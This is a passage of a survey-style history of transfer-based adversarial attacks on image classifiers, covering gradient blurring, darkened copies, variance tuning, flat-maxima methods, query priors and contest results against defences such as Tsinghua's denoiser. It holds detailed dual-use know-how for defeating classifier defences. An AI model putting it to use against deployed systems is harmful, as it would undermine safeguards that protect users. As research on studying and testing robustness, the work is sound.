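| 1 | ½ · 3 + ¼ · (−1) | 1.25 | + | + |
| 2 | ¼ · 3 + ½ · (−1) + ¼ · 2 | 0.75 | − | + |
| 3 | ¼ · (−1) + ½ · 2 | 0.75 | + | + |

The middle pixel now moves in the same direction as its neighbours. For small changes, a step of size 1 along the original signs raises the surrogate's loss by 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, while a step along the blurred signs raises it by only 3 − 1 + 2 = 4. However, the perturbation no longer depends on the middle pixel differing from its neighbours.

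The assumption is the weak point of the derivation. Dong and colleagues justify it by noting that convolutional networks recognise an object in roughly the same way wherever it appears. They shifted 1,000 images by up to 10 pixels each way and found that the average loss of four networks changed smoothly. But if the loss were identical for every shifted copy, each copy's gradient, once shifted back, would equal the original gradient, and averaging them would produce no blur. The derivation instead assumes that the gradient stays fixed to the pixel grid while the picture moves. The loss measurements do not test this, so the case for blurring rests on its results.

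Toshi-k, who placed fifth in the 2017 contest, had already blurred the gradient, and Sharma and colleagues won the targeted track of the 2018 contest with the same technique. With ten steps and a perturbation limit of 32, a Gaussian blur raised the momentum attack's targeted success against Tsinghua's denoiser from zero to 62.9 per cent, though the surrogates included two of the denoiser's four networks. Random resizing without the blur reached 0.05 per cent. Sharma and colleagues wrote that the effectiveness of smoothing was not well understood.

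### The choice of kernel

Dong and colleagues compared three kernels. A uniform kernel weights all shifts equally, a linear one reduces the weight steadily with distance, and a Gaussian one follows a bell curve with standard deviation $k/\sqrt{3}$. They built adversarial examples on Inception v3 with a perturbation budget of 16 and tested them on eight defences. The table gives the average success rate across the eight defences, in per cent.

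| Attack | No kernel | Uniform | Linear | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 11.8 | 23.5 | 27.5 | 24.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 14.5 | 26.8 | 29.9 | 29.5 |
| DI with momentum | 19.7 | 29.8 | 40.0 | 41.1 |

Every kernel helped, but the uniform one helped least because it gives distant shifts as much weight as the unshifted image. The team chose the Gaussian and varied its width from 1 to 21 pixels. Success against the defences rose until about 15 × 15 and then levelled off, so they used 15 × 15 from then on.

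Against victims without defences, they switched to a 7 × 7 kernel, and the benefit was smaller and less reliable. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the blur raised MI-FGSM's success rate against Inception v4 from 47.1 to 52.4 per cent. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and DI already in use, it lowered the success rate against the same victim from 77.8 to 73.9 per cent. The best kernel therefore depends on whether the victim has a defence, which an attacker without access may not know.

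### Eight defences at once

In the main test, the team averaged the logits of four undefended surrogate networks (the two Inceptions, Inception ResNet v2 and ResNet-152) and attacked them with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps. They tested the resulting images on the three ensemble-trained networks, the top three defences from the 2017 contest, and two defences that preprocess the image. One of these applies JPEG compression, and the other randomly drops pixels and fills the gaps smoothly (total variance minimisation). The table gives success rates in per cent.

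| Victim | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with TI | DI with momentum | DI with momentum and TI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 ens3 | 50.5 | 76.4 | 66.0 | 84.8 |
| Inception v3 ens4 | 48.3 | 74.4 | 63.3 | 82.7 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble-trained | 32.8 | 69.6 | 45.9 | 78.0 |
| Tsinghua's denoiser (1st) | 38.6 | 73.3 | 57.7 | 82.6 |
| Random resizing and padding (2nd) | 32.8 | 68.3 | 51.7 | 81.4 |
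| Anil Thomas (3rd) | 43.9 | 71.4 | 63.7 | 83.1 |
| JPEG compression | 67.7 | 77.2 | 82.5 | 83.4 |
| Total variance minimisation | 50.1 | 72.1 | 64.1 | 79.8 |
| Average | 45.6 | 72.8 | 61.9 | 82.0 |

The combined attack fooled the eight defences 82 per cent of the time on average and the denoiser 82.6 per cent of the time. Blurring contributed more than random resizing, especially against the strongest defences.

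Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, had already defeated the denoiser in a harder test, where the attacker had full access. They treated the denoiser and its classifier as one network and ran a standard iterative attack on the whole. A budget of 4 was enough to reduce its accuracy to zero and to produce any chosen label every time. They wrote that the "oblivious" attacker of Tsinghua's own tests is so weak that resisting one is of no practical use, and that in their experience, defences that fail with full access tend to fail without it too. The 2019 result, obtained with surrogates that had no denoiser in front of them, confirmed this for the denoiser.

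The 2019 result shows that much of the defences' robustness in 2017 depended on the kinds of attack that contestants submitted. Dong and colleagues concluded more broadly that the defences of the time were far from providing real security. Two features of the test limit how far its results apply to an attacker facing an unknown system.

The eight defences have a lot in common. According to *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019), the top four contest defences all include the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 behind their preprocessing. At least two more of the eight had the same kind of training, so a perturbation that defeats ensemble adversarial training defeats most of the eight. Tsinghua's denoiser had trained on multi-step adversarial examples, but the classifiers behind it and the ensemble-trained networks had not. The test therefore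 provides little evidence about classifiers trained directly on such examples.

The team also chose its 15 × 15 kernel by measuring success against five of the eight defences it was attacking, including the denoiser. A real attacker without queries would have to guess the size. Success rates are flat beyond 15, so a rough guess would probably be enough, but the team chose to blur heavily because it knew the target models had defences.

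Comparisons across papers are also risky. The same momentum attack fooled ens3 37.6 per cent of the time in Tsinghua's 2017 tests, 22.8 per cent in Xie's and 50.5 per cent here. The tests used different images, surrogates and numbers of steps, and slightly different budgets. A gain in one of these papers is meaningful only relative to that paper's baseline.

### Attention or frequency

Differences in attention are one possible explanation for why blurring works, and frequency is another. Any perturbation can be broken down into waves, with high-frequency waves alternating from one pixel to the next and low-frequency ones changing slowly across the image. Blurring the gradient removes most of the high frequencies. If the 2017 defences resisted high-frequency noise and little else, a blurred perturbation would get past them whichever parts of the image they relied on.

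Sharma, Ding and Brubaker tested whether low-frequency perturbations work better because they are smooth or because the attack has a smaller space to search. They restricted the momentum attack to low frequencies, for example the lowest 128 × 128 of the 299 × 299 components (about 18 per cent), and compared it with attacks restricted to equally many high, middle or randomly chosen frequencies. All these restrictions shrink the search space by the same amount, but only the low-frequency one makes the perturbation smooth. The low-frequency attack beat the other restricted versions in every setting, so the smaller search space does not explain its advantage.

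The low-frequency attack also beat the unrestricted attack by a wide margin against defended models. The preprocessing steps of the top four contest defences gave the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 almost no extra protection when placed in front of it, and the denoiser gave none. Low-frequency perturbations fooled defended models about as easily as undefended ones. The restriction did not help attacks transfer between undefended networks, which fits TI's small and uneven gains on such networks. Filtering the perturbation with a Gaussian blur instead of removing frequencies gave the same pattern of results.

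The frequency explanation accounts for TI's results at least as well as the heat maps do, without the doubtful step in the derivation. The two explanations are compatible, since a model trained to ignore fine noise may well rely on other parts of the image. If the frequency explanation is right, ordinary and defended networks are both vulnerable to smooth changes, and the defences removed only the vulnerability to fine ones. Sharma and colleagues could not say whether smooth perturbations are inherently harder to resist or whether adversarial training had included too few of them.

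Restricting the attack to low frequencies did not make targeted attacks transfer to defended models, even at a perturbation budget of 32. On CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, the restriction weakened attacks against the best adversarially trained network. With full access to the network, the success rate fell from 54.6 per cent using all frequencies to 26.5 per cent using only the lowest 4 × 4.

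Smooth perturbations are also easier to see. Sharma and colleagues found that people could notice low-frequency changes at a budget of 16, although the objects remained recognisable, whereas they judged unrestricted perturbations imperceptible even at 32. The limit on each pixel does not account for this difference, so a blurred attack at 16 is easier to see than the 2017 entries it outperformed. Dong and colleagues ran all their main tests at 16, the largest of the contest's four budgets, so the 82 per cent does not measure how well the defences would have resisted blurred perturbations too small to notice.

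## Variance tuning and the search for flat maxima, 2019 to 2025

Random resizing changes the image before the attack computes its gradient, and blurring changes the gradient afterwards. Other researchers, mostly outside Tsinghua, studied where the attack should compute the gradient. MI-FGSM computes it at one point per step, the current image. Later attacks use a point slightly ahead of the image, darkened copies of the image, or dozens of random points around it. The attacks that use many points transfer much better but need between five and several hundred times as much computation.

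### Looking ahead

Kun He's group at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan took up the analogy between building an adversarial example and training a network. Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a refinement of momentum from 1983, often trains networks better than momentum does. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, adapted it into an attack called NI-FGSM. At each step, the attack first jumps in the direction of the accumulated total and computes the gradient there:

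$$x_t^{nes} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \mu \cdot g_t, \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{nes}, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t^{nes}, y) \rVert_1}$$

The image then moves by the sign of $g_{t+1}$, as in MI-FGSM. If the gradient accumulated over earlier steps would carry the image past a peak, the gradient beyond the peak points back, so the method corrects its course one step earlier. It still needs only one gradient per step.

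Taken literally, this formula hardly moves the image. The absolute entries of a normalised gradient sum to 1 over all 268,203 pixel values, so even after nine steps the jump changes the values by less than 0.0001 of a level on average. That is too small to produce the differences from MI-FGSM that the group measured, so the group's code presumably scales the gradient differently, for example by dividing by the average absolute entry. MI-FGSM doesn't have this problem because it uses only the sign of the total.

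### Darkened copies

Lin and colleagues also proposed a scale-invariant method, SIM. "Scale" here refers to pixel values, not image size. The attack maximises the average loss over $m$ copies of the image, each half as bright as the one before:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1} J\big(x^{adv}/2^i,\, y\big)$$

"Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks" used five copies of each image, with pixel values multiplied by 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. To justify this, the paper tested factors from 0.1 to 2.0 on 1,000 photographs and found that the average loss of four networks stayed nearly constant between 0.1 and 1.3. The paper argues that a network fed darkened images acts as a new model with about the same loss, which gives the attacker extra surrogates without training. The factor for the darkest copy, about 0.06, is below the tested range.

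As with shifted copies, averaging would be pointless if the network were exactly invariant, because every copy would give the same gradient. SIM must therefore work because the network's responses to the copies are similar but not identical. Lin and colleagues did not know why networks tolerate darkening, but suggested that the normalisation inside each layer might explain it.

The copies helped more than the look-ahead. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, NI-FGSM alone fooled Inception v4 52.6 per cent of the time, and adding the copies raised this to 76.0 per cent. Against the ensemble-trained ens3, the copies raised success from 12.9 to 31.6 per cent. Lin and colleagues then combined both ideas with random resizing and blurring and attacked four ordinary networks at once. These images fooled the three ensemble-trained networks 93.5 per cent of the time on average, against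 79.6 per cent for resizing and blurring alone, and fooled Tsinghua's denoiser 96.1 per cent of the time.

### Variance tuning

Two years later, Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, moved from one point ahead of the image to many points around it. They define the "gradient variance" of an image as the average gradient at $N$ random neighbours minus the gradient at the image itself:

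$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x + r_i, y) - \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

Each entry of the noise $r_i$ is a random number between $-\beta\varepsilon$ and $\beta\varepsilon$. The experiments used 20 neighbours and $\beta = 1.5$, so with a budget $\varepsilon$ of 16, a neighbour's pixel values can differ from the current image's by up to 24. $V$ is called a variance after the variance reduction methods that steady noisy gradients in network training. It is not a variance in the statistical sense, since it has one entry per pixel value and the entries can be negative.

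The attack adds $V$ to the gradient before normalising it. If it computed both at the same point, the gradient at that point would cancel:

$$\nabla_x J(x_t, y) + V(x_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(x_t + r_i, y)$$

The result would be simply the average gradient of the neighbourhood. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* prints the update this way. Wang and He's own algorithm, however, uses $V$ from the previous step, starting from zero:

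$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t, y) + V(x_{t-1})}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x_t, y) + V(x_{t-1}) \rVert_1}$$

The numerator is the average gradient around the previous image plus the change in the image's own gradient since then. Suppose one pixel's gradient was −1 at the previous step and averaged 2 across the neighbouring images, so $V$ is 3. If the pixel's gradient is now −2, the tuned gradient is 1 and the attack raises the pixel, although its own gradient is negative. The image moves at most 1.6 levels per step and the neighbours spread over 24 either way, so the neighbourhoods of the previous and current images nearly coincide. Variance tuning is therefore close to plain neighbourhood averaging, with an added term for the latest change in the gradient.

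Wang and He built adversarial examples on each of four ordinary networks and tested them on the other three and on three ensemble-trained networks. The table gives averages, in per cent, over the twelve surrogate-victim pairs for each type of victim.

| Attack | Ordinary victims | Ensemble-trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 48.7 | 14.8 |
| NI-FGSM | 54.0 | 14.2 |
| MI-FGSM with variance tuning | 70.3 | 35.0 |
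| NI-FGSM with variance tuning | 74.9 | 36.0 |

The look-ahead step improved transfer only against ordinary networks. Variance tuning raised success rates by about 20 percentage points against both ordinary and ensemble-trained networks, which more than doubled the rate against the ensemble-trained ones. Sampling neighbours within ±3.2 pixel levels was enough to improve transfer noticeably. Success against ordinary networks peaked at ±24 levels, while success against defended networks was still rising at that size. Using more than 20 neighbours added little.

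The gain was smaller when the attack already used other methods. Wang and He attacked four networks together, using random resizing, blurring and darkened copies of the image, and measured the average success rate against nine defences. Variance tuning raised it from 85.1 to 88.9 per cent with ordinary momentum and from 83.5 to 90.1 per cent with Nesterov's. The nine defences overlap, as Tsinghua's eight did. Five put processing in front of the same network, ens3, and three are the top contest defences. The ninth, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and can guarantee its answer against small perturbations. It resisted every version of the attack best, but the strongest version still fooled it 77.4 per cent of the time. The guarantee covers only much smaller changes than the attack makes.

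### From average gradients to flat maxima

The average gradient over a neighbourhood is the gradient of the average loss there. An attack that follows it aims to move the image into a region where the loss is high throughout, whereas MI-FGSM maximizes only the loss of the image itself. Wang and He did not describe their method this way, but later researchers explicitly searched for such regions, called flat maxima.

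The search for flat maxima borrows an idea from network training. Researchers have long suspected that networks generalise better when training ends at a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. The usual explanation is that the loss surface for new data is a slightly shifted version of the surface for the training data, and a shift raises the loss less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one. In a transfer attack, the surrogate's loss surface corresponds to the training surface, and the victim's corresponds to the shifted one.

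Suppose the surrogate's loss has a narrow peak of height 10 that falls by 4 per unit of distance, and a broad peak of height 8 that falls by 0.5. If the victim's loss surface is the same but shifted by one unit, an image at the narrow peak has a loss of 6 on the victim, while an image at the broad peak has a loss of 7.5. The image at the broad peak therefore transfers better, although its loss on the surrogate is lower. This result depends on the victim's surface being a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's, which is least likely when the two networks differ most.

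Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), from 2022, applies the idea directly. At each step, an inner attack looks for the neighbour with the lowest loss, and the outer attack then raises the loss there. Ge, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, instead penalise steepness. Their attack, penalising gradient norm (PGN), aims to maximise

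$$J(x^{adv}, y) - \lambda \cdot \max_{x'} \lVert \nabla J(x', y) \rVert_2$$

where $x'$ ranges over a neighbourhood of the image and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Finding the steepest neighbour exactly is impractical, so the attack picks a random one and uses it for both terms.

The penalty is itself a gradient, so following it requires second derivatives. The full matrix of these, the Hessian, would have about 72 billion entries for a 299 by 299 image. The attack needs only the product of this matrix with one direction, $v$, which points straight downhill from $x'$. Two gradients approximate the product:

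$$\nabla^2 J(x')\, v \approx \frac{\nabla J(x' + \alpha v) - \nabla J(x')}{\alpha}$$

Substituting this into the objective leaves a weighted average of two ordinary gradients:

$$(1-b)\,\nabla J(x') + b\,\nabla J(x' + \alpha v), \qquad b = \lambda/\alpha$$

PGN takes a weighted average of the gradient at a random neighbour and the gradient a small step downhill from it. Transfer was best with equal weights ($b = 0.5$). At each iteration the attack does this for 20 neighbours, with pixel values up to 48 levels away, and uses the mean of the results in the usual momentum update.

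Ge and colleagues tested the case for flatness by adding the penalty with a single random neighbour per step, which raised average success against seven victims by 5.3 points for I-FGSM and 7.2 for MI-FGSM. This test does not isolate flatness, because it also takes the gradient at a random neighbour, which may help on its own. The better evidence is that, with 20 neighbours throughout, transfer improved as they raised $b$ to 0.5, so the penalty improves on sampling alone.

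Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, sorted the growing family of flat-maximum attacks by how they define flatness. One can ask how much the loss changes at the worst nearby point or on average over nearby points:

$$\max_{x'} \lvert J(x') - J(x) \rvert \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x'} \lvert J(x') - J(x) \rvert$$

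The same questions apply to the gradient as well as the loss. Qiu and colleagues ran four of these attacks for 100 steps on 100 images. The similarity between successive gradients was only 0.10 to 0.25 in the worst-case attacks, compared with 0.38 to 0.88 in the average-case ones. They conclude that worst-case attacks jump between sharp regions, while average-case attacks settle in flat regions where the loss is mediocre.

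The paper's attack, maximin expected flatness (MEF), combines the two approaches. It computes the average loss over small neighbourhoods, looks for the nearby neighbourhood where this average is lowest, and raises that average. Reusing gradients between the two stages halves the computation. In the paper's tests, MEF beat PGN by 4 points with half the computation and by 8 points with the same amount.

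The average-case objective, which maximises the average loss over an image's neighbourhood, is an imperfect measure of flatness. Where the slope is constant, increases in loss on one side of the image cancel decreases on the other, so the average equals the loss at the image itself, however steep the slope. The objective therefore avoids narrow peaks but does not penalise steepness.

### The cost of sampling gradients

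MI-FGSM computes ten gradients per image for each surrogate. Variance tuning computes one gradient at the image and 20 at its neighbours in each of ten steps, or 210 in all. It never uses the variance $V$ from the last step, so 190 would be enough. PGN computes two gradients for each of 20 neighbours over ten steps, or 400 in all. RAP, with the settings Ge and colleagues used, runs 400 steps and adds ten inner steps to each of the last 300, for about 3,400 gradients.

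The table lists these counts, assuming the usual five copies for SIM, alongside success rates from Ge and colleagues. They built every attack on Inception v3 with a budget of 16. EMI-FGSM, another method from 2021, averages gradients at 11 points along the direction of the previous step's average gradient.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Inception v4 | Inception v3 ens3 | Inception ResNet v2, ensemble-trained |
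|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 51.0 | 22.6 | 10.9 |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 61.4 | 22.5 | 11.5 |
| Random resizing (DI) | 10 | 72.2 | 32.8 | 16.4 |
| Darkened copies (SIM) | 50 | 70.5 | 37.5 | 22.0 |
| EMI-FGSM | 110 | 80.7 | 33.0 | 17.0 |
| Variance tuning | 210 | 74.8 | 41.6 | 25.0 |
| PGN | 400 | 90.6 | 64.6 | 45.3 |
| RAP | about 3,400 | 84.5 | 56.9 | 31.9 |

More computation does not reliably improve transfer. Against Inception v4, random resizing comes within three percentage points of variance tuning while using one twenty-first as many gradients. PGN outperforms RAP throughout with about an eighth of the computation. The sampling attacks are most useful against the ensemble-trained networks, where methods that need little computation remain weak. Adding random resizing to PGN requires no extra gradients and raised its success rate against ens3 from 64.6 to 78.3 per cent.

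These attacks would have been hard to enter in the 2017 contest. Tsinghua's non-targeted entry used most of the time limit to compute 80 gradients per image, and PGN would need 3,200 on the same eight networks. Outside a contest, the extra computing time is a small obstacle. Ge and colleagues needed 96 seconds for 1,000 images with one neighbour per step on a 2018 graphics card, which suggests about two seconds per image with 20 neighbours. The bigger problem is comparing attacks fairly, since part of a new attack's lead over MI-FGSM may come from computing forty times as many gradients.

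### Does flatness explain transfer?

Ge and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory linking flatness to transfer. The link between flatness and generalisation in training, on which their analogy rests, is also uncertain. They cite a comparison of 40 measures in which a sharpness-based measure predicted generalisation best, but other researchers have constructed networks that generalise well from sharp minima, and have found only a weak correlation between sharpness and generalisation in large networks.

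Fan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transferability Bound Theory*, a paper published at NeurIPS 2024, dispute that a flat adversarial example necessarily transfers better. Let $D(x)$ be the victim's loss on an image minus the surrogate's, $\delta$ the perturbation and $F$ the probability the surrogate gives the correct class. Under several assumptions, including a small perturbation, they derive a limit on how far the two models' losses can differ on the adversarial image:

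$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\big[D(x+\delta)^2\big] \le\; & \mathbb{E}\big[D(x)^2 + C\lVert\delta\rVert^2\lVert\nabla D(x)\rVert^2\big] \\ & + (1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\delta\rVert^2\lVert\nabla \log F(x+\delta)\rVert^2\big] \\ & + 2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert\delta\rVert^2 \sum_i \big|\nabla^2_{ii} \log F(x+\delta)\big|\Big]\end{aligned}$$

The constant $C$ is at most 1. The first line measures how much the two models differ on the original image, the second how steep the surrogate's loss is at the adversarial image, and the third how sharply the loss curves there. Reducing steepness alone may not reduce the total, which Fan and colleagues illustrate with $\sin(x^2)$. At its peak near $x = 1.25$, the slope is 0 but the second derivative is about −6.3. Near $x = 0.81$, the slope is about 1.3 and the second derivative is almost 0, so slope and curvature add up to much less than at the peak.

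This objection is narrower than it first appears, because Fan and colleagues equate flatness with a small slope at one point, whereas RAP, PGN and MEF assess a whole neighbourhood, so a sharply curved peak would not be flat by their criteria. Fan and colleagues' own attack, derived from their bound, penalises the average steepness at random neighbouring points, much as PGN does, and Qiu and colleagues list it among the flat-maximum attacks. Using adversarial examples made on a ResNet-50, it fooled two transformer networks 93.5 and 91.0 per cent of the time, compared with 62.6 and 60.8 per cent for RAP.

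The bound is also a weak basis for conclusions about real attacks. Lowering an upper limit on a gap does not guarantee that the gap shrinks, and an image that misses the lowest limit may still transfer well. The derivation assumes a small $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, but with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, its value is about 1,000 for a perturbation that uses the full budget of 16 on a 299 by 299 image. Fan and colleagues further argue that a surrogate need only make predictions close to the victim's on the original images. Tsinghua's 2017 tests suggest that this is not enough, because MI-FGSM transferred far better to ordinary networks than to ensemble-trained ones even though all the networks classified every original correctly.

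Qiu and colleagues use a different definition and reach a more favourable conclusion. They prove a link between the average change in loss over a neighbourhood and the gap between models, and find that this average change matters more than the size of the gradient. The two results are compatible, because a loss that barely changes across a neighbourhood has neither a steep slope nor a sharp curve there.

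*Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) stresses that an attack must keep the loss high while flattening the region around the maximum. Flatness alone is not enough, because a confident classifier's loss is often very flat around the original photograph, and the classifier still labels that image correctly.

More recent attacks mostly refine the definition of flatness. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization* (2025) targets the curvature that it finds missing from RAP and PGN. *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack* (Tao, Peng and Wang, 2026) also measures the loss along the path from the image to the nearby point where the loss is lowest.

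Flatness is a property of the image and the surrogate, so a given set of images is equally flat whichever network it is tested on, and no refinement of flatness can explain differences between victim networks. In a comparison in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), RAP's images fooled a MobileNet 89.1 per cent of the time and a vision transformer 23.7 per cent. PGN's images fooled the MobileNet slightly less often, at 85.9 per cent, but the transformer more than twice as often, at 50.7 per cent.

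*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), by RAP's developers, proves a bound in which flatness and the discrepancy between models are both key components. Fan and colleagues had left the difference between models out of their attack because it is fixed once the attacker has chosen a surrogate. The new version of RAP instead attacks a varied set of surrogates and looks for the worst nearby point separately on each.

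## How the 2017 wins shaped Tsinghua's robustness research

Much of the work on flat maxima came from outside Tsinghua, but TSAIL kept publishing its own transfer attacks. Members of the group were already working on adversarial examples before the contest closed, so the wins don't fully explain its choice of subject. At that point they used transfer as a tool and did not yet study it as a topic. The wins are one of several things that could have changed this.

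### Two papers from the summer of 2017

In June 2017, a month before the contest opened, *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Pang, Du and colleagues, 2017) proposed a defence that tries to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. The team trains a network to give the correct class a probability of zero and every other class the same probability, then flips the sign of the logits. This produces an ordinary classifier that spreads its leftover probability evenly over the wrong classes, which pulls the normal images of each class close together in the last hidden layer. If a new image lands far from the training images of its predicted class, the system returns "not sure". The team tested the defence on the small images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They were still revising the paper in November 2018, so some of this work may have been done after the contest.

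In August 2017, Dong, Su and colleagues, in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, made 500,000 adversarial images, ten for each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, to test whether single units inside a network detect what they seem to detect. One unit in VGG-16 responds most strongly to photographs of bird heads. It also responded to adversarial images of other objects that the network mistook for birds, but not to photographs of birds altered so that the network mistook them for something else. To get images that were not specific to one network, the team attacked AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together, an approach Liu and colleagues had already used.

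Two parts of the August paper resemble the contest entries. The attack combines several surrogates, though it uses a standard optimiser and adds the models' losses instead of averaging their logits. The second half of the paper retrains the classifier with a penalty on the difference between its last convolutional layer's output for a photograph and for the adversarial copy. The winning denoiser learned from nearly the same penalty, but left the classifier unchanged. The contest had begun a month earlier and may already have influenced the work.

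Neither paper aims to fool an unseen model, and Dong's earlier work with Su and Zhu was also about interpretability. The group therefore entered the contest with an interest in adversarial examples and some practice at attacking several networks at once, and had a transfer attack by the end.

### Who carried the work on, and why

Dong, Liao and Pang presented both the winning attack and the winning defence at the conference, according to the programme in *Competition I* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2017). Liao, Liang and Hu, half of the six-person team, did not co-write the papers on the translation-invariant attack or the two later methods described below. Hang Su, who was not in the contest team, co-wrote all three. Zhu, Su, Dong and their students did the later transfer work.

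Dong made robustness research his career. According to his page at Tsinghua University, he received his doctorate in January 2022 and then took a postdoctoral post with Zhu. The page also lists a 2017 internship at Intel Labs China with Jianguo Li, a co-author of the momentum paper. Pang, who began his doctorate under Zhu, worked more on defences.

The group's published reasons are practical. In the momentum paper, Dong and colleagues argue that copying a victim model takes far too many queries at ImageNet's scale, so an attacker should do without them. Liao and colleagues write that white-box attacks are less likely in practical systems, which makes defences against black-box attacks more desirable. In 2019, Dong and colleagues asked whether defences said to resist transferred examples, including the group's own denoiser, really did. These reasons closely match the contest's rules, and the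 first two papers report the wins, so the team may have arrived at the reasons in hindsight.

Those rules could explain the focus even without the wins, because every attacker had to work on transfer or guess the opposing networks. Cihang Xie's team, which came second in the defence track, also turned to transfer attacks in its next paper.

The availability of public model weights is another explanation. A transfer experiment needs several good classifiers, which anyone could download. Adversarial training on ImageNet, by contrast, needs resources that Sharma and colleagues call immense. A university group could therefore compete much more easily on attacks than on robust training.

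Interest in the field was also growing. Kun He's group in Wuhan, which developed the look-ahead and variance-tuning attacks, pursued the analogy Dong had drawn between crafting attacks and training models, though none of its members are listed on the contest report by Kurakin and colleagues. Researchers evidently did not need to win to take up the subject, but they may have needed the contest. It produced open-source entries, a method to beat and a set of 1,000 labelled images, on which Tsinghua tested both its 2019 and 2023 attacks. The contest as a whole probably mattered more than winning it, but we can't know what Dong and Zhu would have studied without it.

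### The contests of 2018

TSAIL kept competing, and in August 2018 it won a live contest for six invited teams in Las Vegas, according to a machine-translated news article on Alibaba Cloud (2018). The teams made targeted adversarial examples against each other's models without knowing anything about those models or querying them. TSAIL credited its win to momentum and to attacking several kinds of network together. Pang also gave a talk on the momentum attack at a GeekPwn event that year, using the abstract of Dong and colleagues.

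The official follow-up to the 2017 contest was the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses, or CAAD 2018. Kurakin, Goodfellow and the Berkeley professor Dawn Song launched it, and the hacking contest GeekPwn (2018) announced the results. This time there was $100,000 in prize money. TSAIL entered with Dong, Pang, Chao Du and Zihao Xiao, and came close to winning every track but won none.

| Track | Winner | TSAIL's place |
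|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted attack | Sharma, Le and Alzantot | 3rd |
| Targeted attack | Sharma, Le and Alzantot | 2nd |
| Defence | Facebook AI Research and Johns Hopkins, including Xie | 2nd |

Two members of the winning defence team, Xie and Yuxin Wu, also won the live final in Shanghai, where TSAIL came third. They got Amazon's celebrity recognition service to identify the show's host as Arnold Schwarzenegger.

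A third contest that year made a rule change that mattered more for the group's research. The organisers of the NeurIPS 2018 challenge, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, wrote in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2020) that the 2017 format had made defence too easy, because resisting generic transferred examples is much simpler than resisting attacks made for one's own model. They let each attack query the victim model up to 1,000 times per image and see only the label it returned. The attack that found the smallest perturbations won.

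Shuyu Cheng and Dong came second in the non-targeted track. They started from an adversarial image made on a surrogate and moved it towards the original with a random walk that kept it misclassified. The winners, Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, took attack directions from eleven surrogates and used queries mainly to find how far to move in each direction. Thomas Brunner and Frederik Diehl, second in the targeted track, biased a random walk towards a surrogate's gradient and found that even very simple surrogates sped it up greatly. In their next paper, Cheng and Dong studied how strong such a bias should be.

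### A surrogate's gradient as a prior

Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, assume that the attacker can query the victim and read its loss. The attacker can then estimate the victim's gradient. One picks $q$ random directions $u_i$ of length 1, moves the image a tiny distance $\sigma$ along each, and records how the loss $f$ changes:

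$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{f(x+\sigma u_i, y) - f(x,y)}{\sigma}\, u_i$$

Each query measures the slope in one direction, but a 299 by 299 image has $D = 268{,}203$ dimensions. By the paper's formula for the estimation error, an estimate from 50 random queries has a cosine similarity of only about 0.014 with the true gradient. An attack can increase the loss with such a poor estimate, but it needs many steps.

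The surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1 and written $v$, is a free guess at the right direction. Cheng and colleagues mix it into every random direction:

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\, v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\, w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to $v$, and $\lambda$ sets how far the attacker trusts the surrogate. At $\lambda = 1$ every direction is the surrogate's gradient. The best value depends on $\alpha$, the cosine similarity between $v$ and the victim's true gradient:

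$$\lambda^* = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \le \dfrac{1}{D+2q-2} \\[2ex] \dfrac{(1-\alpha^2)\big(\alpha^2(D+2q-2)-1\big)}{2\alpha^2 Dq-\alpha^4 D(D+2q-2)-1} & \text{in between} \\[2ex] 1 & \text{if } \alpha^2 \ge \dfrac{2q-1}{D+2q-2} \end{cases}$$

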